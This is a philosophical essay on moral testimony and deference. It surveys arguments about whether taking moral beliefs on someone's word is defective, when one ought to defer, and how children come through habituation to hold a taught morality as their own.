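Hills objects that none of this is unique to testimony. A person may hear that helping the needy is right and immediately want to help, and the belief may fit easily with everything else she thinks. Another may "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care very much. Someone may just see that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to any of his other moral judgements. Hills adds that trusting a reliable person could be a first step towards a better character, with integration coming later.

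Howell could accept much of this. He claims only that, other things being equal, a person who holds a belief by deference is worse off than if she had reached it another way, and he thinks people should often defer anyway. But his account is most convincing about people who defer a great deal, such as Urkel, who gets all his basic moral beliefs from an app. It is less convincing about someone like Ursula, whose character would hardly suffer if she looked up one answer.

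### Missing feeling

Fletcher starts from the fact that pure moral deference is rare and sounds strange. In *Moral Testimony: Once More With Feeling* (2016), he imagines a man on holiday with tickets to a boxing match. His friend Ruth tells him that the stadium is on 21st Street and that it is wrong to watch boxing. If the man later says, "It's on 21st Street. Ruth told me," nobody will think this odd. If he says, "It's wrong to watch boxing. Ruth told me," people will suspect that he is joking or only reporting Ruth's opinion. Fletcher doubts that Hills's account can explain this, because concern for moral understanding or moral worth is rarely people's reason for not deferring.

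Fletcher also finds the same oddness where moral worth is not at stake. It is strange to believe that a painting is beautiful merely because Ruth said so, or to let a doctor decide whether one would be better off giving up athletic achievement for somewhat better health, though it is normal to ask the doctor how to become healthier. Yet people happily rely on someone else for the meaning of a Spanish word. He therefore looks for something that moral judgements share with judgements about beauty and about one's own good.

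His explanation of the moral case begins with feelings such as anger, guilt and resentment. People have these feelings in response to features they think they see in a person or an act, and experience them as deserved. They can't summon them at will, even for a large reward. If a friend tells you that her cousin did something immoral but is interrupted before she can say what, you may believe her, but you don't yet have anything to be angry about. David Enoch, who defends moral deference, has also suggested that people expect a moral judgement to come with an emotional response to whatever makes the particular act wrong.

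Fileva replies that a judgement can be respectable without any feeling. Someone who reads about a calamity in a distant country may judge it terrible, for good reasons, and not be distressed. People might wish he felt more, but they wouldn't say he had formed his opinion in the wrong way.

People who defer can also have the feelings that fit the judgment. Ada already knew how farms treat animals when her teacher told her that eating meat was wrong, and she might well have felt guilty about her next Sunday roast. Fletcher himself notes that adults have many beliefs about which facts make acts wrong, so they can often guess the reason for a verdict when none is given. His account fits the interrupted friend much better than it fits Ada.

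### Being oneself

Andreas Mogensen proposed in 2017 that the trouble with moral deference is a lack of *authenticity*. On this view, people expect someone's moral beliefs to express who she really is, and a borrowed belief does not. Mogensen offers this to explain people's unease about deference, without claiming that the unease is justified. He calls the value of authenticity "uncertain" in his paper's title, and Brick, in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, counts him among the philosophers who see nothing wrong with moral deference.

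Fileva objects that authenticity matters only once a person has met the demands of morality. A cruel man who becomes kind on his sister's advice may be less true to himself, but he is a better man. If relying on Google Morals would make Eleanor more likely to treat others rightly, her interest in being herself is a poor reason to refuse. This objection is strong against authenticity as a justification for avoiding deference, but weaker against it as an explanation of why people avoid deference, because they may care about being themselves more than they should.

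The account also needs to say which beliefs are a person's own. If Ben consults his deepest convictions about meat, he will find ones he took from his teacher. They can't be inauthentic just because someone taught them to him, or nobody would have an authentic moral belief. Presumably a belief becomes a person's own through what he does with it after learning it, so a belief taken from someone else need not stay inauthentic.

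### Doing one's share of the thinking

Fileva thinks all these accounts go wrong by considering each person in isolation. If a friend works out the tip in a restaurant, she says, nobody asks why the others didn't do it themselves. But adults who let a friend work out a moral question for them need some excuse, such as an emergency or being drunk. People expect them at least to have tried.

Her explanation is that people in modern Western societies treat morality as something to work out together. They leave physics to physicists because they think that is the best way to discover truths about physics, but they think moral truths are best discovered by hearing from everybody, since anyone may have an argument or a reaction that shows the others they are wrong. Every adult therefore has a duty to use her own judgement, much as citizens have a duty to take part in politics. In Shakespeare's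 *Henry V*, two soldiers tell the disguised king that they don't know whether his cause is just. One of them adds that they needn't ask, because if the cause is wrong, their obedience clears them of the crime. Fileva thinks the soldiers fail in their duty because they decline to form an opinion of their own, even though they don't defer to the king's moral opinion.

Google Morals, an imagined app that always gives the right moral answer, raises a difficulty for this account. On this account, a community should hear from everyone because nobody's judgement is good enough alone. A community with the app would not need its members' opinions to find the truth, yet many people would still feel uneasy about relying on it. Fileva could reply that people learned to distrust deference in a world without perfect advisers, and that the habit persists when they imagine one. Their unease would then be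 understandable but mistaken.

Fileva admits that the practice she describes isn't universal, since some traditional and religious communities expect most people to defer. She prefers her own society's practice, partly because an authority may turn out to be selfish, and because even a wise person can't take in every point of view. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral testimony, moral virtue and the value of autonomy*, similarly considers the legitimacy of moral testimony as much a moral or political question as one about knowledge. Fileva's argument works well for towns like Ben's, because if everybody takes their view of meat from one teacher, nobody is left to notice if she is wrong. But it has little to do with Eleanor, because when she asks a friend about a single question, her community loses about as little as it does when one person fails to vote.

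### Are the cases badly chosen?

Sliwa thinks philosophers have blamed deference for faults that have other causes. In one of her examples, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake and can't decide whether saving the child is worth ruining his new suit. He phones a friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. As with Dave's question about torturing babies, the alarming thing is that he needed to ask. Sliwa compares him to a colour-blind person, who is right to rely on others about colours.

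Eleanor's question is hard, so she isn't at fault for not knowing the answer. According to Sliwa, her mistake is to settle a controversial question by asking one person. A collector would make the same mistake if experts were split over whether his Monet was a fake and he picked one of them to believe. In other cases, people ask for the wrong reasons. A woman may consult her mother about every moral decision so that she can blame her mother when things go badly, and a scientist may leave all the interpretation of his data to a colleague for the same reason.

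Sliwa compares these cases with ordinary requests for moral advice. In one, a couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's parents to pay more than half the cost, since the bride's parents have less money and have offered less than half. The couple may know that his parents would gladly pay, but they worry that self-interest is swaying them. In another, a journalist named Anna is about to travel to a dangerous region and can't decide whether evading her family's questions would amount to lying. Hardly anyone objects when these people ask a friend and accept the answer. If moral advice is a kind of moral testimony, as Sliwa holds, then moral testimony can't be bad in general.

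Sliwa makes a similar reply about moral worth. Someone who doubts her own judgement, and asks a more reliable friend because she wants to do right, has done a right thing for a good reason, so asking can itself have moral worth. If her next act deserves less than full credit, Sliwa attributes this to the asker's ignorance, not to the testimony. She compares the asker to a weak swimmer who calls to a friend to rescue a drowning child, and thinks it would be silly to worry about whether the swimmer gets full credit. This is a good defence of asking, but it doesn't refute Hills's main claim, because someone who acts on a friend's answer may still not be acting for the reasons that make the act right.

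Lewis (2019), in *A defense of the very idea of moral deference pessimism*, replies to the advice cases with a trilemma that depends on what Anna does with her friend's answer.

1. She may treat it as one piece of evidence and weigh it against her own thoughts. In that case she isn't deferring.
2. She may defer because she has to decide what to do. If she is short of time, or has good reason to distrust her own judgement, this can justify deferring. But pessimists claim only that there is always *some* reason against moral deference, which other reasons can outweigh.
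3. She may take her friend's word for how the considerations balance. Suppose she believes outright, solely because her friend said so, that she ought to tell her family, and will go on believing it until she finds a reason to stop. Lewis thinks that Anna is then just as troubling as Eleanor.

The first two answers are convincing. The third depends on a reaction that not everyone will share. Anna has thought about the question and knows the arguments on each side, whereas Eleanor asked her friend *instead* of thinking. Even if Anna ends up deferring completely, she seems less open to criticism.

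Lewis also argues that explanations like Sliwa's, even taken together, can't cover every troubling case. The Google Morals example supports his claim. A user might ask the app a question hard enough that her ignorance is excusable. She knows the app is reliable, so disagreement among her friends need not worry her, and she sincerely wants to do right. None of the three faults Sliwa identifies is present, but something still seems to be missing.

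Lewis's defence succeeds partly by making pessimism more modest. His pessimist objects only to moral beliefs that rest entirely on someone else's word and that the believer intends to keep, and accepts that even these are sometimes justified. Sliwa's journalist and Lewis's pessimist could ask a friend the same question and follow the same advice, but they would disagree about whether the journalist should regret having had to rely on it.

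### A local preference for autonomy?

Williamson suggests that hostility to moral deference may come from the individualism of some Western societies, and points out that it is far from universal. He imagines a woman of wide experience whom people consult about difficult conflicts. Her advice has generally led to outcomes that almost everyone later considers fair. Someone who follows it without question might be accused of being spineless. He could reply that the decision affects other people, and that his first duty is to do right by them, not to protect his own autonomy. He probably won't understand why her advice is best, but Williamson notes that he wouldn't understand it any better if he ignored her.

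In *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference*, a talk at the Australian National University in August, McGrath (2026) defended the moral worth explanation against both Sliwa and Williamson. She assumed that people can get moral knowledge from any source that gives them other knowledge. By her account, Williamson now treats unease about pure moral deference as a parochial preference that needs therapy more than a theory to justify it. McGrath holds that the unease is justified, because someone who purely defers can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.

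Even if only some societies feel this unease, they may be right to feel it. Williamson argues that people today know slavery is wrong although other societies have accepted it, so he can't dismiss an attitude just because it is local. His charge counts against philosophers who rely on the unease alone as evidence, but the ideal of moral worth has support from cases that involve no deference, such as Kant's two shopkeepers. The ideal also differs from a preference for autonomy. A man who thinks everything out for himself but helps his neighbours only to improve his reputation is independent, yet his help has little moral worth. A meek woman who usually does as others tell her may still act with moral worth when she sits up with a sick neighbour because he is in pain.

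McGrath therefore seems to be right that the loss is real, and Williamson that it may matter less than getting the decision right. If Williamson's wise woman can save a family from a serious injustice, it would be self-indulgent to ignore her in order to act for better reasons.

McGrath also argued that her explanation does better than authenticity accounts on a range of cases about artificial moral advisers, machines that people consult about what they ought to do. Such an adviser might learn a woman's values so well that it always gives the answer she would have reached after long reflection. Relying on its answers is arguably authentic, because they fit who she is. But if she doesn't know what supports an answer, she still can't act for the reasons that make it right. Anyone who feels that she is missing something therefore has a reason to prefer McGrath's explanation. A defender of authenticity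 might reply that a belief is a person's own only if she has grasped the reasons for it herself, but the two explanations would then be hard to tell apart.

### One borrowed belief, or all of them

Eleanor, who asked her friend a single question, doesn't lose the same things as someone with Google Morals, who could go on asking for the rest of her life.

One loss in any pure deference, however brief, is that the person isn't responding to whatever makes the act right or wrong. Suppose Eleanor believes that eating meat is wrong only because her friend said so. If she turns down a steak tonight, she deserves less credit than she might have, and if her host asks for a reason, she can only mention her friend. She may understand the reasons next month, and her later refusals will then be better, but she will still have acted on trust tonight. Even a perfect teacher couldn't prevent this loss,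 because it follows from what deference is. It is usually small, and well worth bearing for a pupil who would otherwise have got the answer wrong.

A person who briefly defers to someone else's moral judgment often lacks feeling about the case, but not always. Whether she does depends on how much she already knows about it and whether she cares about those involved.

The damage to character, by contrast, comes mainly from continual deference, which Lewis notes is what Hills has in mind when she worries about people failing to develop their own moral judgement. A person who borrows one answer still has plenty of chances to practise, but someone who looks up every answer never does, and she will be helpless if she can't look one up during a quarrel. Continual deference is also the main threat to authenticity and to a person's contribution to the common search for moral truth. A woman with many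 convictions of her own can borrow one and still be herself, and her neighbours can still learn from her about everything else. If she borrows them all, she has nothing of her own to contribute and no settled view against which to test the next thing she hears. Lacking such a view could be disastrous with a human teacher, though it would be harmless with Google Morals.

Brief deference can also become lasting. *Moral deference and morally worthy attitudes* argues that deference strongly discourages people from trying to acquire the sensitivity they would need to respond to moral reasons themselves. That is plausible about Eleanor, who asked her friend so that she wouldn't have to think and can stop now that she has an answer. But Sliwa describes a woman who can't tell when her emails are rude, relies on a friend to tell her, and may gradually learn to notice the rudeness herself. A trainee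 doctor similarly learns to read X-rays by asking a supervisor about the difficult ones. The trainee keeps looking at the X-ray after the supervisor has told her what it shows, and Eleanor could likewise keep thinking about whether to eat meat after her friend has answered.

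## When ought one to defer, and how far?

Someone who takes a friend's word on a moral question loses some credit for what she then does. But if she trusts her own judgement and is wrong, someone else may suffer. Some philosophers therefore think we sometimes have a duty to defer.

### Enoch's argument from risk

The best-known argument for this view comes from Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*. It runs roughly as follows:

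1. Other things equal, a person ought to minimise the risk that she will act wrongly and so wrong others.
2. Sometimes she has good reason to think that someone else is more likely than she is to be right about a moral question.
3. She then lowers her risk of acting wrongly by acting on that person's judgement instead of her own.
4. So in such cases, other things equal, she ought to defer.

Knutzen's *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency* retells one of Enoch's examples. When violence breaks out in the Middle East, Enoch, who is Israeli, gets caught up in the national mood and regrets it weeks later. His colleague Alon reaches the sober view much sooner. When the next conflict begins, Enoch thinks he has most reason to adopt Alon's opinion, especially if he has to act on it, for instance by voting.

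The example suggests one way to avoid the recognition problem. Enoch can check Alon's record against his own calmer judgement, because when he calms down he repeatedly comes to agree with the view Alon held from the start. The check would be worthless, though, if Enoch agreed only because Alon kept talking to him. By Hyun's strict definition this isn't pure deference either, since Enoch knows that war impairs his judgement. But the argument would apply equally to Ada if her teacher were simply better at judging how much animal suffering matters.

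Moller (2011) argues in *Abortion and Moral Risk* that someone who has found fault with every argument against an act still has a duty to consider that she may be mistaken. Otherwise, she would be free to ignore a large chance of doing something terrible, even if she could avoid it without giving anything up. A man who stakes the family farm on a complicated financial calculation should admit that such calculations often go wrong, even if he can't find an error in this one. People can also make moral mistakes when they know the facts. John Newton, the slave trader who wrote "Amazing Grace", later condemned practices he had long known about and wrote, "Custom, example, and interest had blinded my eyes".

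Moller thinks moral risk is a reason against an act, but one that other reasons can outweigh. People don't have to avoid every moral risk, and they couldn't, since almost anything they do carries some. Enoch's argument also allows other reasons to outweigh the risk, because it includes the words "other things equal".

Enoch agrees that there is something "fishy" about moral deference, even when it is a duty. In his own summary, *Moral Deference*, he traces this to the emotions that go with moral judgements and to what those judgements are about. People expect one another to care about the particular things that make acts right or wrong. Philosophers call this *de re* concern, whereas *de dicto* concern is the desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. If Ada gives up meat purely on her teacher's word, she may be trying to avoid wrongdoing without caring much about pigs.

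Enoch adds that opaque moral evidence in general makes people uneasy, not just deference. Suppose Ada wore a reliable bracelet that flashed whenever she was about to do something wrong. Living by the bracelet would feel strange, even though she would not be deferring to anybody. But ignoring the flashing and hurting someone would be worse.

### How good must the adviser be?

Suppose that Ada faces a hundred yes-or-no moral questions. She would get 70 of them right by herself and her adviser would get 90 right, and their errors are independent, so that neither is more likely to be wrong when the other is. On average, their answers would divide like this:

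| | Adviser right | Adviser wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ada right | 63 | 7 |
| Ada wrong | 27 | 3 |

Ada and her adviser disagree on 34 questions, and the adviser is right about 27 of those, or 79 per cent. If Ada always defers, she gains 27 right answers and loses 7, so her score rises from 70 to 90. A pupil who had learned from her adviser would probably share many of the adviser's mistakes, so their errors wouldn't be independent and they would disagree less often. Always deferring would still raise her score by 20.

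But Ada can't be sure how good her adviser is. Suppose that a sound adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and a corrupt one only 30 per cent, perhaps because he profits from bad answers. If the adviser is sound with probability *p* and Ada always defers, she will be right with probability 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*), or 0.3 + 0.6*p*. This is better than her own 0.7 only if *p* is greater than two thirds.

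A beginner may find it hard to be that confident. In the earlier invented example, a teacher who had passed all of a beginner's tests still had only a 60 per cent chance of being good. If "good" there means "sound" here, Ada would be right 66 per cent of the time if she deferred, and would do better on her own. A weaker judge, who is right only half the time on her own, does better by deferring as long as the teacher's chance of being sound is above one third.

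Enoch's argument therefore depends heavily on the choice of teacher. It gives Ada a reason to follow a better judge, but not a method for finding one. Tests like Goldman's matter because they can move her confidence above or below the threshold. Sreenivasan suggests making the search easier by looking for experts in a single virtue. Anyone who knows what kindness is can see that it is kind to help an old lady across the street. Someone who reliably does such plainly kind things is probably a good judge of harder questions about kindness, though not necessarily of what is right overall.

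The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a sound adviser permits something that Ada thinks is wrong, and there is a 21 per cent chance that he is mistaken. If going ahead wrongly would be more than about four times as bad as holding back needlessly, Ada does better to hold back. The same reasoning could apply to Ben. If he avoids meat needlessly, he misses some pleasant meals, but if he eats it and his teacher is wrong, he may have taken part in something much worse. Moller reports that philosophers are often willing to take this kind of argument for vegetarianism seriously. So if Ben has any serious doubt, the duty to reduce moral risk may require him to avoid meat even though he still thinks his teacher is probably right.

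### Should a command replace one's own reasons?

Enoch's argument is about following someone's judgement, but teachers and governments also give orders. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His answer, the *normal justification thesis*, resembles Enoch's. According to this thesis, which *Can Raz’s Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021) quotes, a person normally has authority over someone who is likely to comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by accepting that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself.

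Raz also holds that an authority should base its directives on those same reasons, and that a directive then replaces them. Suppose an adviser weighs animal suffering against price and family custom, then tells Ada not to buy meat from a certain farm. If Ada adds this instruction to her own reasons, she counts the suffering, the price and the custom twice. If she follows it only when it agrees with her own weighing, she gains nothing from the adviser. In the numerical example, she would be right only 21 per cent of the time when she overruled a sound adviser.

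*The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that for Raz a legitimate command gives people an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Ada may still think about the price of meat, provided she doesn't disobey because of it. Raz makes an exception where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well. This plausibly covers choosing a career, but is less convincing for decisions whose burdens fall mainly on other people.

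In *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy*, Robert Paul Wolff (1970) argued that no autonomous person can accept such authority. He thought that anyone able to reason has a duty to take responsibility for her actions, which means making the final decision about what to do. She may learn about her obligations from others only as mathematicians learn from one another, by hearing an argument and seeing that it is valid, and not by trusting them as people trust an explorer's reports of places they haven't seen. On a sinking ship she may do what the captain orders, because people would die in the confusion if she didn't. But she would do the same if everyone were following an ordinary passenger, so she isn't recognising the captain's right to command.

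Wolff admits that it is sometimes reasonable to give up one's autonomy, as patients do when they follow a doctor's orders. This weakens his case. If Ada may let a doctor decide her treatment because the doctor knows more, Wolff needs to explain why she may not let someone with better moral judgement decide a moral question for her. Raz replies, in a passage Kirby quotes, that autonomy doesn't mean deciding every issue on its merits, because a person also exercises her judgement when she decides whose authority to accept.

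Kirby points out that this reply works only if people have reliable beliefs about who has authority. Raz accepts this in one place, writing that "to exist authorities must be knowable", but Kirby finds other parts of his work that suggest the opposite. The requirement seems right for a moral learner. If Ada can't tell a good teacher's commands from a bad one's, the good teacher's wisdom is of little use to her.

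Raz seems to have the stronger argument here. Wolff says that taking responsibility includes gaining knowledge and examining one's motives, and someone who does this honestly may discover that another person judges better. But Wolff is right that people remain responsible for what they do on another's orders. If Ada's adviser turns out to be corrupt, she is still responsible for having followed him.

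### Deferring to people with more experience

Some people judge particular moral questions better because of what they have lived through. In *Why You Ought to Defer* (*Feminist Philosophy Quarterly*, 2022), Pearlman and Williams argue that others have a duty to defer to members of marginalised groups about their experience of being marginalised. In their main example, a café owner has marked an all-gender toilet with a whimsical picture, such as a mermaid. A non-binary customer tells the owner that the sign is harmful but doesn't explain why.

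Pearlman and Williams think the owner should believe the customer if the owner has good reason to think the customer knows more about the matter, has no good reason to reject the claim, and owes the customer trust. They add that dismissing people's accounts of their own mistreatment is disrespectful, especially when others have long ignored people like them. They call the owner's deference impure because the customer also knows relevant non-moral facts that the owner doesn't.

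Other considerations can override the duty. If several people with the relevant experience disagree and none seems more trustworthy, the owner has no duty to believe any particular one of them. If most members of the group reject the claim, she should at least suspend judgement. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries that the people who get a hearing are often the more privileged members of their group. Pearlman and Williams reply that listeners should seek out others, and that picking the one person who already agrees with you doesn't count as deference.

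They also distinguish believing what someone says from acting on it. Suppose a friend tells you that a teacher molested her years ago, but she once lied to you about something similar. You may not have enough reason to believe her, but you should still comfort her and warn her if a film contains sexual violence. This fits Enoch's reasoning about risk, because being kind to someone who has lied does little harm compared with being callous to a victim. The case for acting on her word alone would be much weaker if it meant getting the teacher dismissed, since he might be innocent.

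It is also hard to say how far someone's experience qualifies them to judge. A woman who uses a mobility scooter knows better than most people which buildings she can't enter, but she may not know best how the town should divide its money between ramps and a women's refuge. Pearlman and Williams limit the duty to defer to what people say about their experience as members of a marginalised group, but even "you should take the sign down" goes a little beyond reporting an experience.

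Their view gets support from Karen Jones, who argued that Peter should have trusted the women in his cooperative house. In *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, Jones and Schroeter (2014) suggest that moral competence is patchy, so someone who understands justice in public life may fail to see it in the family. People who overlook this tend to think "convince me, or you must be wrong". Jones and Schroeter compare them to a dean who threatens to block a philosophy appointment because he can't see for himself why the candidate's work is excellent. They expect such overconfidence to be most common among people in dominant positions. Excluding these people from a joint decision may not be an option, because they might then refuse to support it, so they sometimes have to take other people's reasons on trust.

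If a person's moral competence varies by topic, a single figure such as 70 per cent is misleading. Ada might be right about promises 95 per cent of the time but do no better than chance about sexism at work, so she should defer more readily about sexism. This doesn't help her much with the question of eating meat, because the animals, whose experience matters most, can't testify.

### Does accepting good advice need an excuse?

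Sreenivasan calls his defence of moral deference "a plea without excuses". He agrees that it is better to be able to answer moral questions for oneself, if only because a reliable adviser isn't always available. But he sees nothing wrong with accepting Gina's word that generosity doesn't require paying for a cousin's hotel.

Suppose the man in Sreenivasan's example can't understand why Gina is right. He can accept her answer, guess or do nothing, and none of these will give him understanding. Sreenivasan concludes that the value of understanding gives the man no reason against deferring, not even one that other reasons outweigh. Suppose instead that the man could work out the answer himself, and that doing so would be best. He would then be at fault if he deferred, but equally at fault if he guessed. Sreenivasan infers that the man's fault is deciding not to think the question through, and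 that deferring adds nothing to it.

This is more permissive than pessimism, though the practical difference may be small. Howell, a pessimist, allows that it might almost always be right to defer when working out the answer oneself would be very burdensome, because otherwise one is likely to do something impermissible.

Sreenivasan's argument is convincing about the moment of decision. But the man may be able to understand next week what he can't understand tonight, so he could accept Gina's answer now and ask her about it on Sunday. However, someone who has an answer from a reliable friend may never return to the question, whereas someone who has guessed knows it is still open.

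### How far to go

Knutzen defends a moderate pessimism, on which there is a standing presumption against moral deference that strong enough reasons can override. He thinks how people sustain a moral belief matters more than how they acquire it. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a student who accepts his professor's moral conclusion without following the reasoning. If the student later comes to see the point by thinking about it, there is little wrong with how he began. If he still believes it years later only because the professor said so, something has gone wrong, though nobody would object if he still relied on someone else's word for a fact about arctic foxes.

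Knutzen gives four reasons for the presumption:

- People who defer can't justify their conduct to others by giving the reasons on which they actually hold their beliefs.
- A community of people who defer is worse at correcting its moral norms, and mistakes spread through it quickly.
- Moral norms bind everyone and expose people to serious blame, so those who live under them should understand what they are for.
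- Borrowed answers leave people less able to reason about new cases.

A single act of deference does little damage in any of these ways. Knutzen thinks people clearly must defer when they have to act, the stakes are substantial and they reasonably believe someone else is better placed to judge. Deciding whether to withdraw life support from a patient in a coma might be such a case. If nothing is urgent, people can suspend judgement and keep thinking.

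Knutzen objects that Enoch's view demands far too much deference. Because Enoch finds no significant moral reasons against deferring, he seems committed to saying that people should defer whenever someone else is more likely to be right, however little is at stake. Knutzen compares moral agents to parents, who needn't hand over their children just because somebody else would raise them slightly better.

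The comparison is weaker when strangers are the ones harmed. Children usually gain something from being raised by their own parents, but a stranger whom Ada wrongs gains nothing from her having thought for herself. *High stakes for third parties* therefore limit her freedom to rely on her own judgement. Knutzen considers such cases fairly exceptional for most people, but they can be hard to identify. Ada makes a high-stakes decision whenever she chooses what to eat if animals matter as much as her teacher says, but hardly ever if they matter very little. She can't settle how high the stakes are before deciding whom to believe, because the stakes are part of what the teachers disagree about.

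*Commands that shock* call for a limit on deference. Wolff mentions that someone might obey every command except orders to do certain things, such as killing. One has good reason to make such exceptions even if one trusts the person giving the orders. Suppose Ada is 90 per cent sure that her teacher is sound. On very plain moral questions, Ada is right 99 per cent of the time, a sound teacher 99.9 per cent and a corrupt one 70 per cent, and their errors are independent. If the teacher then orders something that seems plainly wrong to Ada, the chance that the teacher is sound falls from 90 per cent to about 25, because a sound teacher, though a better judge than Ada, would very rarely give such an order.

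Shock can also mislead people. A slaveholder, for example, might have been shocked by a command to free his slaves. Shock is a better reason for refusing to harm someone than for refusing to stop harming them.

Deferring repeatedly on the same kind of question carries a further risk. Suppose Ada is 80 per cent sure that her adviser is sound, and defers on a hundred similar questions. She can expect 78 right answers instead of the 70 she would get alone, but there is a one-in-five chance that the adviser is corrupt and she will get only about 30. She would also miss the chance to improve. If thinking about each answer afterwards raised her own accuracy to 80 per cent, she would gain by deferring again only if she were more than 83 per cent sure that the adviser was sound.

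Not everyone can improve in this way, and Knutzen expects people to think for themselves only if they have the relevant capacities. Peter couldn't apply the women's explanations to new cases, so he would have had good reason to trust their judgment about the next applicant too.

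## How does a learner come to hold a taught morality as their own?

An adult who has accepted a friend's moral verdict can go on thinking about it, because she already knows how to weigh reasons. A small child doesn't yet know how, and her parents have to stop her hitting people long before she could follow an argument against it, so they train her in habits first and explain later. Peters (1974), in *Reason and Habit*, made this a well-known problem in the philosophy of education, writing that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition".

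Peters used "reason" to mean more than an ability to argue. Cuypers (2014) explains that for Peters a rational morality rests on a few general principles: impartiality, attention to people's interests, freedom, and respect for persons. These principles shape the more specific rules that a culture supplies. A girl who has always given up her seat to older people is reasoning in this sense when she asks whether a pregnant woman needs it more.

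Habit seems a poor preparation for asking such questions. People do habitual things without considering why, and a child who has spent years obeying her parents may lose the urge to ask. Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, notes that this is not a logical paradox. But it is a difficulty for anyone who thinks, as Aristotle did, that upbringing makes people good, because Aristotle did not explain in detail how habits lead to independent judgement. Peters himself expected studies of child development to supply part of the answer.

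### Learning that before learning why

Aristotle said that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. One might object that someone who does just acts must already be just. Tang explains in *Virtue Through Habituation* that Aristotle replied with an example from grammar. A beginner can produce a correct sentence by luck or by repeating it after a teacher, while someone who knows the language produces it from her own knowledge. Similarly, a child can do what a just person would do without doing it the way a just person does. To do it that way, she would have to know what she is doing, choose it for its own sake, and act from a firm and settled character.

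Myles Burnyeat's essay *Aristotle on Learning to Be Good* (1980) explains how practice could make a taught morality the learner's own. Aristotle's listener has to know that certain acts are fine, or noble, before he learns why, and on Burnyeat's reading he doesn't fully know this just because his parents have told him. In Burnyeat's comparison, someone may believe on good authority that skiing is enjoyable, but she only really learns it by skiing until she enjoys it. In the same way, a child learns that sharing is fine by doing it, under guidance, until she takes pleasure in it for what it is. She learns the reasons later, and they explain something she already values. A child who heard an argument about fairness without first forming the habit would not see why fairness mattered.

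Pleasure alone may not bring a learner to hold a taught morality as their own. Howard Curzer, whose objections Vigani discusses in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, thinks that punishment, the threat of it and eventually shame contribute more. Owning up to a broken window isn't pleasant even for a good person. Vigani replies that shame differs from fear of punishment. A child who grows up among people who say "thank you", and who wants to be like them, feels ashamed when she forgets and proud when she remembers. Fear makes her think about what her parents will do to her, whereas shame and pride make her think about what sort of person she is. That seems right, and it explains how an act that is unpleasant in itself can still bring some pleasure.

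Vigani also uses "please" and "thank you" to show that training need not be mindless. Parents say the words themselves, often before the child can talk. Later they correct her requests, then only ask "What do you say?", and finally just raise an eyebrow, so she has to work out what she has left out. Training also affects what people notice. An expert cricket batter can tell a good deal about where the ball will bounce from the bowler's stride and release, while a novice learns little from the same movements. A child whose parents keep asking whether everyone has had a turn may similarly come to notice who hasn't.

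Still, parents could use the same patient prompting to teach a girl to give way to her brothers. Vigani's example shows that a habit can leave room for thought, but the girl may think about her habit and find nothing wrong with it.

Harðarson finds a fuller answer to Peters in John Locke, who thought that reason depends on the habit of waiting. According to Locke, people usually act on their most pressing desire. His example is a drunkard who knows that drink is ruining his health and his estate but still goes to the tavern at the usual hour. People can avoid this by holding a desire back while they consider whether to act on it, since considering can create a new and stronger desire. But holding back takes practice. Locke thought that a child who never learns to submit to other people's reason will scarcely submit to her own when she is old enough to use it. If he is right, making a child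 wait for her turn also teaches her to think before she acts.

### From a rule to a new case

Suppose that when Ada was three, her mother told her to share and made her let her cousin play with her trains. At first Ada knew only the rule, and followed it because her mother was watching. Tang describes how, in such a case, the children can then play happily together, and the one who shared can learn a little about what a kind act is and why it is good.

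After many such afternoons, Ada shares before anyone asks. She also notices her cousin's face when he has nothing to play with, though the rule doesn't mention it. When she is five, her mother tells her that he gets sad when the others leave him out, just as Ada does. Ada understands at once, because she has seen that sadness in him and felt it herself, and she now has a reason to share besides the rule.

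At eight, Ada sees a new girl standing alone in the playground and asks her to join a game. Her mother never taught her to do this. The rule about sharing her things doesn't cover it, since Ada has nothing to hand over, but the reason for the rule still applies. A year later, a friend wants a turn with Ada's asthma inhaler. Sharing it would follow the rule but not serve its purpose, because nobody is sad about not having an inhaler, and the medicine might harm the friend. Ada refuses, making an exception her mother never mentioned.

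### Copying a teacher and wanting to do better

Ada could not have got this far just by copying. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), compares becoming good with learning a practical skill, such as playing the piano. A beginner has to copy her teacher, but she must also work out what to copy, which might include his phrasing but not his habit of humming. Annas adds that the pupil must want to grasp the point of what she is doing, to do it for herself and to do it better. Otherwise she acquires only a routine, like a driver who sets out for the beach on a Saturday and takes her usual road to work out of habit. A good pianist's fingers also move without deliberation, but she can adjust at once to a singer who slows down.

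The comparison with skill is a good answer to Peters, since nobody finds it paradoxical that pianists begin with scales. But virtue, unlike skill, depends on motive. A carpenter can be excellent and care only about money, as Tang points out, whereas someone who gives only to win fame isn't generous. Edward Slingerland, who writes on early Chinese thought, concludes that nobody can start learning virtue without already having the right motive. Tang answers that only motives that conflict with virtue hinder learning it. A child might first share because she wants someone to play with, but that motive can develop into wanting to share for its own sake.

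Learning morality also differs from learning the piano in how learners judge their progress. A piano pupil can usually hear whether she has improved, but a moral learner has to judge partly by values she got from her teacher. Ben could therefore sincerely try to improve on his teacher's views and make them worse.

### Telling someone, and helping them see

Hills distinguishes two ways of teaching morals. In *transmission*, a pupil believes the teacher's conclusion on the teacher's word and gets second-hand knowledge, as when Ada's mother told her to share. In *propagation*, the teacher helps the pupil see for herself why the conclusion is true, which gives her first-hand knowledge. Ada's mother did this when she pointed out how Ada's cousin felt. Ada's teacher only transmitted her verdict about meat. To propagate it, she could have taken Ada to a pig farm and asked how a pig in a crate differed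 from Ada's dog.

Propagation gives a pupil some protection against a bad teacher, because she can look at the pig and the dog and find the comparison unconvincing. This protection is limited because a clever teacher can choose what the pupil looks at.

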